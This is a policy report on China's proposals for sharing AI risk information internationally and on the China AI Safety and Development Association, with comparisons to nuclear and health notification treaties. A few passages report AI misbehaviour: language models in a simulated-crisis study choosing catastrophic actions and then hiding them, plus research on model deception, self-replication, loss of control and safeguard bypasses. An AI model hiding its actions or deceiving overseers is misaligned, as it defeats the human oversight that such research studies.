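# China's proposals for sharing AI risk information internationally, and the China AI Safety and Development Association

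## What it takes for countries to warn each other about AI risks

Since 2023 China has proposed that governments exchange information about the risks of artificial intelligence, and since 2025 it has set up bodies that could handle the exchange. Chinese institutions launched one of them, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). A much larger one, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is an intergovernmental body that so far exists mainly as a founding treaty, which governments signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The proposals differ in what information countries would share, who would send and receive it, and whether sharing would be mandatory. For a government that wants timely warning of a dangerous AI system abroad, these differences matter more than the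 general wish to cooperate, which nearly every government shares. The obvious comparison is with the network of AI safety institutes that other countries formed in 2024 without China (the Network), now officially the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference is a Chinese-led international body with contributors from several continents. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The boundary therefore moves as the technology advances, which makes it awkward to write into a treaty.

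An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are publicly available. If a flaw turns up in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can fix it for every user at once. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall it, and everyone with a copy must decide whether to act on a warning.

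An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems or researches their risks. At the first AI Safety Summit, on 2 November 2023, the UK government announced its own institute to evaluate risks from frontier models. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called this a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus, because "safety" in English covers harm in general while "security" usually implies an adversary.

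The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) points out that it covers AI safety, AI security, cybersecurity and several neighbouring fields. A Chinese proposal to share information about *anquan* risks could therefore cover a model that escapes its developer's control, a thief who steals the model, or both. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, noted that the ambiguity often blurs which type of extreme risk a Chinese speaker has in mind. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge with the single word *anquan* in its Chinese title and the phrase "AI safety and security" in its English version. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence", in which foreigners read their own worries into a Chinese text. This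 is a reason to give more weight to what a document commits people to do than to its vocabulary.

### Four activities under one name

"Information sharing" covers at least four activities, which require very different amounts from governments. Exchanging best practice means sharing methods, such as how to test whether a model helps with bioweapons or which safeguards to require before release. It is the easiest to agree on because nobody has to reveal anything about a particular system. Sharing test results requires more, because a result concerns a specific model and may embarrass its developer or reveal the model's abilities to a rival. Incident notification means telling other parties about a specific harmful event when it meets a set trigger, and within a set time. In joint monitoring, several countries watch for AI threats together, with pooled data or shared staff.

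Suppose testers in one country discover that a widely used model writes working attack code against the software that runs power grids. They could publish their testing method without naming the model, which would count as sharing best practice. They could send other governments the model's name and scores. If somebody then used the model to black out a city, a notification duty would oblige the government concerned to tell its neighbours within hours. Joint monitoring, with analysts from several countries looking at the same data, might have caught the preparations. Only the last three would give other countries useful risk information, meaning findings about dangerous abilities, flaws or actual harm that they could use to protect themselves.

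Test results are also harder to share usefully than they seem. The World Internet Conference warns that the same model may yield different conclusions under different risk classifications, benchmarks and adversarial tasks, so a score is of little use to a recipient who doesn't know the test conditions. Countries therefore need shared best practice in testing before they can share other risk information effectively, because governments that test differently will struggle to interpret each other's warnings.

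Governments have gone furthest on the kinds of cooperation that demand the least of them. The World Internet Conference graded 24 countries on public evidence up to 31 August 2026. It found relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, aligning standards and sharing evaluation protocols in 14 countries. It found them in only 7 for cross-border risk notification, case sharing and joint exercises, and in 6 for reporting incidents and near misses. These numbers are rough. The indicator behind the 7 combines notification with case sharing and joint exercises, and 13 of the 24 countries are high-income ones, which scored better overall, so the world as a whole probably does worse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, similarly reports that companies and governments learn about AI failures and attack patterns in isolation and share the lessons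 "inconsistently, if at all". It ranks information and incident sharing second in importance among its priorities.

### Two treaties and a six-question test

Governments already operate two notification systems for dangers that cross borders. One is the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a treaty of seventeen short articles reproduced by the Centre for International Law. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted it in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The other is the World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks, the *International Health Regulations*, which the WHO's overview describes as legally binding on 196 countries. They took their present shape in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and member states amended them again in 2024.

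Both texts settle the same six matters, which are a reasonable test for any scheme meant to provide warnings about AI.

| Question | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | Article 1: an accident at a listed kind of facility or activity, with an actual or likely radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | Article 6 and Annex 2: any event that may amount to an international health emergency; a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new human influenza is enough |
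| Who must send it? | Articles 1 and 2: the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility or its operator | Article 6: the state where the event occurs, through a national focal point |
| Who receives it? | Articles 2 and 4: the states at risk and the IAEA, which informs the others | Articles 6 and 11: WHO, which passes on what other states need in order to respond |
| How fast? | Article 2: "forthwith" for the alert and "promptly" for the details, with no limit in hours | Annex 1: capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours; Article 6: notice within 24 hours of the assessment |
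| What stays confidential? | Article 5: only what the sender gives in confidence | Article 11: WHO informs states in confidence, and holds back notifications from general circulation until certain conditions are met |
| What happens next? | Articles 5 and 6: regular updates, and prompt answers to affected states as far as practicable | Articles 6, 12 and 15: further reports; WHO's head decides whether there is an emergency and, if so, issues temporary recommendations |

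Under both agreements, the conditions that trigger a warning can be met before anyone is harmed. The nuclear convention applies when a release is likely and could affect another country. The health rules combine a general procedure for judging unfamiliar events with a short list of diseases that countries must report without making that judgment. An official who confirms one case of smallpox does not have to estimate how bad the outbreak might get, and cannot argue that the case is too minor to report. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the 2024 changes to the health rules line by line.

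The nuclear convention places the duty to report on states, even when a private firm runs the plant, because it covers accidents at facilities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction or control. Article 7 also requires contact points in each country and at the IAEA to be available continuously, and the health rules have the same arrangement.

The nuclear convention and the health rules differ on deadlines, but the difference matters less because both let a state report an event before understanding it. A nuclear notice contains the data "as then available", and later messages add the rest. The nuclear convention has operated for forty years without an hour limit. The health rules allow up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report once it reaches the national level and another 24 to notify WHO, so three days can pass within the rules. A scheme that made governments wait for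 a complete account would be slower than either, whatever its deadline.

A government may still prefer to keep quiet, and the health rules are the stronger of the two in that case. WHO may take up reports from unofficial sources and ask the state concerned to verify them, and Article 10 gives that state 24 hours to make a first reply. States must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours about evidence of certain risks outside their own territory, such as infected travellers arriving from abroad. If the state where the outbreak is happening refuses WHO's help, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it. Before the 2024 amendments, the rules used "may" instead of "should" for this.

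Neither treaty seriously punishes states that fail to give warning. A state can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins the nuclear convention, and the committee created by the 2024 health amendments must be "non-punitive". Critics of the health rules have long complained of poor compliance. The six questions assess only what a scheme requires of its members, so a good score does not show that they will comply. Some questions also matter more than others. A scheme that doesn't specify what triggers a warning or who must send it creates no duty to warn, but a scheme with a vague deadline can still work.

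Chinese-led work on AI governance has drawn on both systems. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the nuclear convention among its institutional precedents and calls WHO's system a valuable reference for AI information sharing and early warning, but cautions that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. A year later, the World Internet Conference suggested common reporting fields, cross-border contact points, escalation criteria, response deadlines and a boundary between confidential and public information. This list closely matches the six questions, but it doesn't specify how many hours the deadlines should allow or which events must trigger a report. The contributors were not speaking for any government.

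### Why AI is harder

A government can usually find out about a reactor accident or disease outbreak on its territory, but the first evidence of an AI incident tends to be in a company's logs. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure with eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and applies it to ten cases. In one, a Chinese-linked, state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The researchers concluded that for most types of incident, developers are almost alone in seeing the danger early, and they have the least institutional incentive to report it.

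Developers do not see everything people do with their models. A company may notice that its model gave someone weapons advice but never learn whether that person used it. It sees even less when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. Intelligence services, journalists and independent auditors uncovered some of the cases that company data would not have exposed.

The nuclear solution, a duty on the state that covers its private operators, can work for AI only if the state can make its developers share information. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and that they protect whistleblowers. Voluntary promises are weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave half credit to one company's promise to inform governments about a dangerous model, because the company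 had written only that it "may" or would "aim to" do so.

A warning about a weakness in an AI model can also help people exploit it. Knowing the wind direction and the height of a radioactive plume doesn't help anyone cause a second accident. But a precise account of the wording that gets a model past its safeguards lets others do the same, and the more it helps defenders reproduce the problem, the more it helps attackers. If the model is open-weight, the weakness may remain in every copy that nobody updates. An AI scheme would therefore need stricter confidentiality rules than the nuclear convention, which lets recipients use information freely unless the sender objects. It would also have to settle who gets the technical details and who is told only that a problem exists. This is hardest to agree on when governments suspect each other of wanting to use the attack themselves.

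Countries also lack a shared threshold for issuing a warning. *The Closing Window* reports that it is difficult to translate test scores into a level of risk, and harder still to draw clear red lines from them. Existing laws differ. Gomez and colleagues show that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The European Union's AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" but gives developers no way to measure it. Both laws mostly cover harm that has already occurred. Under the Californian law, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if death, injury or property damage follows.

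Gomez and colleagues propose an equivalent of the smallpox list, under which help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model would each trigger immediate escalation, with or without confirmed harm. Using their procedure, they escalated five of the ten cases for international coordination and marked two for an alert. They discarded three, including an alleged ricin plot, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The sample is small, and the researchers concede that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The ricin case still shows the difficulty of deciding when to warn, since a government that waits to confirm AI's role may wait too long, but warning without confirmation will produce many false alarms.

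Some AI harms have no starting moment, so a 24-hour notification deadline has no event to run from. For example, OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest adapting a method from banking, where firms track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. This would require a baseline and an agreed way of counting the harms, and most of the data for a baseline belongs to the developers.

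## 2023 and 2024: China's first proposals and the campaign for a Chinese safety institute

President Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The short statement of principles has a preamble and eleven points on subjects from privacy to climate change. In the preamble, China asks all governments for more "information exchange and technological cooperation on the governance of AI" and for joint work to prevent risks. China submitted the text again to a United Nations commission in 2025, and the official English version appears in *Contribution by China* (2025), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

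That sentence refers to information about governance. The Chinese original, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, likewise says states should exchange information "in AI governance" (在人工智能治理中). The wording covers laws, standards and policy plans, so a government could satisfy it by sending its neighbours a copy of its new AI law. It would also cover findings about a dangerous model, but China did not ask for them.

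The Initiative leaves most of the six questions from the nuclear and health treaties unanswered. Every country is a sender, and China also welcomes companies, research institutes and individuals as participants in governance. The Initiative names no recipient, although in the final point China supports UN discussions about an international institution for AI, which could one day take that role. It sets no trigger or deadline for reports, and the phrase "rapid and effective response" refers to how authorities should manage AI systems of different risk levels. The only confidentiality rules concern personal data. The ninth point covers what happens after an exchange, providing for risk assessments, "policy communication" and the sharing of best practices as steps towards a broad consensus. This is the least demanding kind of information sharing. No government signed or ratified the Initiative,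 so it could not have created a duty to warn.

China's stress on sovereignty affects how much could be built on its proposals. China's text says that anyone who supplies AI products or services abroad should respect the host country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese version adds that suppliers should accept the host country's jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖), which the English version leaves out. This principle could help with warnings, because a country where a Chinese company runs a chatbot could cite it when ordering the company to report serious incidents there. It would help less with an open-weight model that the country's citizens download and run themselves, and not at all with a model still inside a Chinese laboratory. A government that didn't want to answer questions about such a model could cite the ninth point, which requires "full respect for differences in policies and practices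 among countries".

China also holds that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. In the same point it opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It named no country, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In that point China also calls for releasing AI technologies on open-source terms. A government that endorsed the whole Initiative to improve information exchange would therefore also be siding with China on export controls and open release.

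### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Shanghai

Britain invited China to its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 despite considerable controversy. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, represented the Chinese government. Reuters reported that he offered more dialogue on AI safety with all sides and insisted that countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI". He also referred to the Initiative, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, and his delegation asked for a larger role for developing countries.

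China then joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It is more explicit about danger than China's Initiative, which mentions terrorists' misuse of AI and the need for human control but no particular kind of attack. The signatories accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop safety policies in their own countries. They also resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

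A research network of that kind would produce general knowledge about risks. None of the signatories committed to telling the others about a particular model or incident, and they only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling harmful capabilities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment noted in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and for that reason he did not treat China's signature as proof of deep concern among its top leaders. Chinese officials had often publicly worried about being excluded from international AI rule-making, and signing kept China involved.

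Chinese representatives also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They did not sign the statement in which other governments announced their ambition to build a network of safety institutes (Elmgren and Guest, *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, November 2024).

On 4 July 2024 the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, issued a Chinese alternative, the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Its safety section starts with data security and privacy. The declaration promises to protect AI systems against hacking and malware and to cooperate against terrorists and criminal groups that use AI. It encourages each country to set up a testing system based on levels of risk. It does not repeat the Bletchley language about catastrophic harm.

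The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) is more precise about cooperation than the Initiative. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's version contains a promise to share "policies and practices of AI testing, assessment, certification and regulation" with international organisations and professional institutes. Shared testing practices would help governments understand each other's warnings, but a country could keep this promise without disclosing any test results. It is also unclear who made the promise, because the text uses "we" throughout and has no list of signatories, whereas the Bletchley Declaration lists every participating country.

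Foreign Minister Wang Yi took the same offer to the United Nations in September 2024, as part of an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for developing countries. China listed ten things it would do, mostly in training, infrastructure, data and industrial cooperation. The tenth was the offer to share testing and regulatory practices. The plan also aims, in general terms, to assess AI risks jointly and build cross-border risk assessment frameworks under the UN.

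On 9 September 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* to implement the Initiative. The risks it lists include the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the possibility that AI might become uncontrollable. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the framework recommends tracking and sharing information about AI safety incidents, but its technical measures mostly do not address the frontier risks it lists. The framework is not a formal standard, so companies could ignore the advice. Abroad, the closest China came to incident reporting was co-sponsoring an American resolution at the UN General Assembly in March 2024 that included a passage on third parties reporting AI misuse.

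### How the idea of a Chinese institute grew

While diplomats worked on these texts, a small group of Chinese scientists and policy advisers wanted China to have an AI safety institute. Some had worried about extreme risks for years. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI system able to improve itself would bring catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. In May 2023 several leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed it and later became one of the main promoters of a Chinese institute.

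Britain and the United States gave the group a model when they announced their own safety institutes at Bletchley. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest history and draws on interviews with dozens of people. It describes no sign of a Chinese counterpart until June 2024, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research body, held its annual conference. On a panel there, the American-based researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. At the same conference, the head of the Chinese company Baichuan compared advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. The following month, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, publicly called for an institute, as did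 Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu.

In July 2024, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers also proposed what such a body might share. In a report whose lead drafter was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who advises China's State Council, they called on governments to treat the products of safety research, such as risk assessment tools, as public goods and distribute them through international networks of safety institutions. Chinese and Western scientists went further in Venice that September. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they called on states to encourage safety institutes and emergency preparedness, including agreements through which national AI safety authorities would coordinate in a crisis. That comes closer to a warning system than anything China's government had proposed, but the signatories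 were speaking for themselves.

The Communist Party's leadership gave the campaign its biggest encouragement in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years. The plenum's decision included a commitment to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the English translation by the Party's Central Institute of Party History and Literature. Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

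The clause appears in a passage on public safety, alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The leadership asked for systems of "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biosecurity, but only for oversight of AI. Many observers nevertheless took the clause as a hint that a Chinese institute was coming, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers. The decision did not mention an institute, and an oversight system could just as well mean new duties for existing regulators.

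By then Beijing and Shanghai were already competing. Shanghai's city government set up the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July, as a partnership between a research centre at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the city's information security testing centre. Beijing's government followed on 3 September with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, under the municipal bureau for the economy and information technology. Zeng became its director, and his deputy came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The Beijing institute abbreviated its name to "Beijing-AISI", in the style of the British and American bodies, and hosted the UK institute for a meeting in October. Elmgren and Guest read this as a bid for national status. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous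 year, found no news of any activity by the Shanghai laboratory after its launch.

Others joined the campaign, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In June 2024 Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In a speech at the UN that September, he showed a slide presenting a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of an institute. A website with the same Chinese name was online that month, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), but it named no people or member organisations. The national body that launched in Paris the following February used that Chinese name.

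At the end of 2024 China still had no official national institute. Elmgren and Guest offered three reasons for the delay. Officials were competing over who would control AI safety policy. A country that wants to lead AI governance might not want to copy an Anglo-American invention. And China risked creating an institute to join the Network and then being refused membership. When the Network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, some Chinese experts attended sessions, but China was not a member.

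### Concern about catastrophe, or a seat at the table

China's leaders may have supported an institute in 2024 because they had come to fear catastrophic risks, or because they wanted China represented in talks that other countries had started without it.

The best evidence of real concern comes from documents for a domestic audience, because a government gains little diplomatic standing by warning its own officials. The Party's study guide to the Third Plenum, translated by Interpret: China as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, tells officials to take account of AI's unpredictable risks. It urges them to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to stop pursuing growth at the expense of safety. In June 2024 CAICT called AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear of an AI takeover as a reason to test models.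 Scientists such as Yao could also reach officials more easily than their American counterparts, since academics fill many of China's advisory bodies. Concordia AI counted about 18 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2024, up from about seven in 2023.

It is harder to establish how far this concern reached China's top leaders. The study guide lists lost jobs, damage to privacy, and challenges to law, ethics and international norms as specific harms, but does not mention extinction or loss of control. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on controlling large general-purpose models, but its author was an official in Jiangsu province. Chinese policy advisers also often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and catching up with the United States remained a priority throughout.

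The evidence for the diplomatic motive is more direct. The study guide gives three reasons for regulating AI safety, and one is "participating in and leading the global governance of AI". It lists the British summit, American standards and European rules as steps other powers had already taken. Yao and Zhang argued for an institute partly so that China could join the growing network of institutes. Singer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation", while the experts who built the institution seemed sincerely worried. Their interviews make this the best-informed judgement available, though they already knew what body China had created when they made it.

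The diplomatic motive explains China's conduct in 2024 less well. China declined to sign the Seoul statement and then did not name an institute in time for the San Francisco meeting. Fear of a public refusal would explain this, as would the rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai, but a government that badly wanted a seat had reason to settle the rivalry sooner. Most likely, worried experts came up with the idea, and officials, who were less worried, came to see its diplomatic use.

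The motive affects what information a Chinese institute would have. An institute for representing China abroad needs well-connected experts who speak good English, but one that could warn other countries also needs findings about Chinese models, and in 2024 other bodies had access to those models. Developers of public chatbots and image generators had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and let officials test them before release. The register grew by 238 systems that year, to 302. But the tests mainly covered political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, and Elmgren and Guest thought the regulator, which also runs online censorship, was poorly suited to international work. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with chemical weapons, came mostly from research institutes like CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

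## Since February 2025: the China AI Safety and Development Association

Three months after the Network's first meeting, China presented its counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. On 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched CnAISDA. It is a shared name for existing institutions, not a new agency with its own testers, and this largely determines what it can tell other countries about dangerous AI.

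### The launch in Paris

China sent a more senior delegation to Paris than to Bletchley Park, with Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attending as Xi's special representative. But the delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author went to several of the side events. Most speakers at the launch were academics or heads of research institutes. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, one of the organisers, published the fullest account. Its *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that more than 60 experts attended and over 140,000 people watched online. Much of the day had little to do with safety institutes. One speaker described AI in farms and hospitals, and a law professor explained China's plans for AI legislation.

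Xue Lan, who chaired the event, said that CnAISDA would implement China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and represent China in dialogue with foreign safety institutes. In the Initiative, China had asked only for exchanges about AI governance, so it was a modest starting point for sharing warnings about AI risks.

Two foreign guests wanted more. Max Tegmark called for powerful AI systems to pass strict safety evaluations before release, as medicines do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that governments can mostly handle deepfakes and misinformation at home, but that preventing a loss of control over frontier AI depends on the few countries with the most advanced technology. On that view, China needs a direct channel to the other leading AI countries, whatever happens at the UN.

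Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, had announced the new body a day earlier at a forum of the Tony Blair Institute. Asked why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that it had an equivalent, a network with government support. She said that many Chinese ministries, institutions and companies already worked on AI safety, and that a network would let all of them take part and "share knowledge and information". *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by CISS, the Tsinghua security studies centre that she leads, gives her answer at length. She seems to have meant mainly sharing among Chinese organisations, since she listed international dialogue as a separate aim.

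### A network in Chinese, an association in English

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders stressed safety for a foreign audience and development for a domestic one. The founders may also have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the international Network.

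The founders' English wording was too inconsistent to read much into this. Fu called the body a "network" in English, both in Paris and in an op-ed in the *South China Morning Post*. Xue's institute put "development" first in the headline of its English report and "safety" first in the closing paragraph. The Chinese name describes the body better, because an association normally has officers, and DigiChina found that the founders had announced no director and that the website listed ten experts without giving their roles.

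### Members and leading figures

CnAISDA centres on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. Three Tsinghua units appear repeatedly in the record: Xue's Institute for AI International Governance, Fu's security studies centre, and the computer science institute that Andrew Yao directs. CnAISDA's other academic members are Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

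Three members are state-backed laboratories, of which Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest technical record. It trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform for comparing models on hundreds of tests. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. The framework sets red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception by a model and self-replication. A companion report assessed 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which should make its results easier for British testers to interpret.

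The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence brings Chinese and foreign researchers together at its annual conference and has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In March 2025 the United States put the academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but the limits are unclear for technical subjects, and many American researchers will probably avoid the academy.

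The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao also heads, co-organised the Paris launch. Its researchers contributed to a Tsinghua study that tested 12 language models on 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI reported that many of the models chose catastrophic actions and then tried to hide them.

The last two members, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), are both under the industry ministry. CAICT tests models, helps set standards and provides the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance, a body of Chinese AI companies. CCID is a surprising member because it has done little on AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and provides testing services to the defence sector. Singer and colleagues think CCID may have been included for administrative support, or to represent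 industrial development alongside the safety experts.

The association's members do not include the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that checks chatbots before release, or the city-backed institutes in Beijing and Shanghai that had competed for the national role.

The four people most closely associated with CnAISDA have different kinds of influence. Yao gives it scientific standing and has warned of catastrophe more bluntly than the other three. At the 2024 World AI Conference he compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue has the closest ties to policymaking. In 2021, a government advisory committee he chaired published ethical norms requiring AI to remain under human control.

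Zeng Yi sat on the UN's advisory body on AI and has briefed the Security Council about extinction risk. His Beijing institute is not part of CnAISDA, but CnAISDA lists him as an expert because he also works at the Institute of Automation. Fu is CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although her name was not on its website when Singer and colleagues checked.

Fu also defended open-source AI at the launch. She accepted that people can misuse open models more easily, but argued that openness helps outsiders find faults, and she criticised the opacity of some large companies' models. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report* and shared the Paris stage with her, was more worried about misuse but agreed that open models are easier to inspect. If they are right about inspection, foreign testers can learn a good deal about China's open-weight models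 without China's help, but they would still need China to warn them about unreleased models.

### The six-point initiative

At the launch, the organisers distributed an *Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development* in Chinese and English. Singer and colleagues reproduce both versions, which differ in ways that matter for warnings. The table includes every line about sharing information, testing or early warning.

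| Part | English version | Difference in the Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Countries have set up safety institutes to speed up evaluation, research and standard setting | None of substance |
| Point 1: global framework | Safety institutes foster dialogue on common risks and share best practices, with the UN as the central platform; the international community "keeps abreast" of the most advanced AI systems and can curb dangerous models | The international community should "fully understand" (充分了解) these systems |
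| Point 3: substantial risks | Scientists and governments seek consensus on risks and red lines, and "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | No thresholds; the text proposes giving early warning of such systems (进行预警) |
| Point 4: transparency | Research institutions, companies and governments share information on safety standards, regulation and technical research | Specifies that these are institutions, companies and governments "of all countries" (各国) |
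| Point 5: technical safeguards | Research networks and expert panels identify and assess risks worldwide; countries exchange research and technical tools | The expert group would also carry out testing (测试评估) |
| Point 6: capacity building | Leading AI countries help others with testing and validation platforms and policy exchanges | Countries would build the testing platforms jointly (共建) |

Point 2 is about joint action against disinformation, terrorists and organised crime, and has no such line.

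Most of these lines concern best practice. The founders used the words "information sharing" only in point 4, and they limited it to standards, regulation and research. A company could share all of that without disclosing that its model had helped someone design a pathogen. The founders went further in the first point, because keeping the world informed about the most advanced systems would require developers to disclose what they are building, perhaps before release. The text doesn't assign this job to anyone.

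The third point comes closest to a warning system. The English version proposes thresholds but does not call for anyone to be warned when a system crosses them, while the Chinese version proposes a warning without specifying what would trigger it. Neither version specifies who would send the warning, who would receive it, how quickly, or which details would stay confidential. AI Frontiers says the founding document "establishes" early warning thresholds, but the founders only proposed that scientists and governments set them.

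The initiative is not binding. Its founders presented it as a set of proposals, with no signatures or procedure for joining, and used verbs such as "encourage", "call on" and "urge". MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called CnAISDA "semi-governmental", but its member universities and think tanks cannot commit the Chinese state to anything. The members could have promised, without a treaty, to share their own test results with foreign institutes, but they did not do so in Paris.

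### Staff, powers and duties

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. By comparison, the British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues reported no change in October 2025, when CnAISDA still had no Chinese-language website. Soon after the launch, Geopolitechs described CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

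Members test models under their own names and with their own staff. CAICT, for example, invited companies to register for its first batch of safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. This is risk information that a bank in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya could act on if the results identified the models. The think tank released the evaluations itself, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with its assessment of the 18 models. Publication reaches everyone at once, but the publisher decides when to publish and what to leave out. It is also a poor way to report a weakness that attackers could use immediately.

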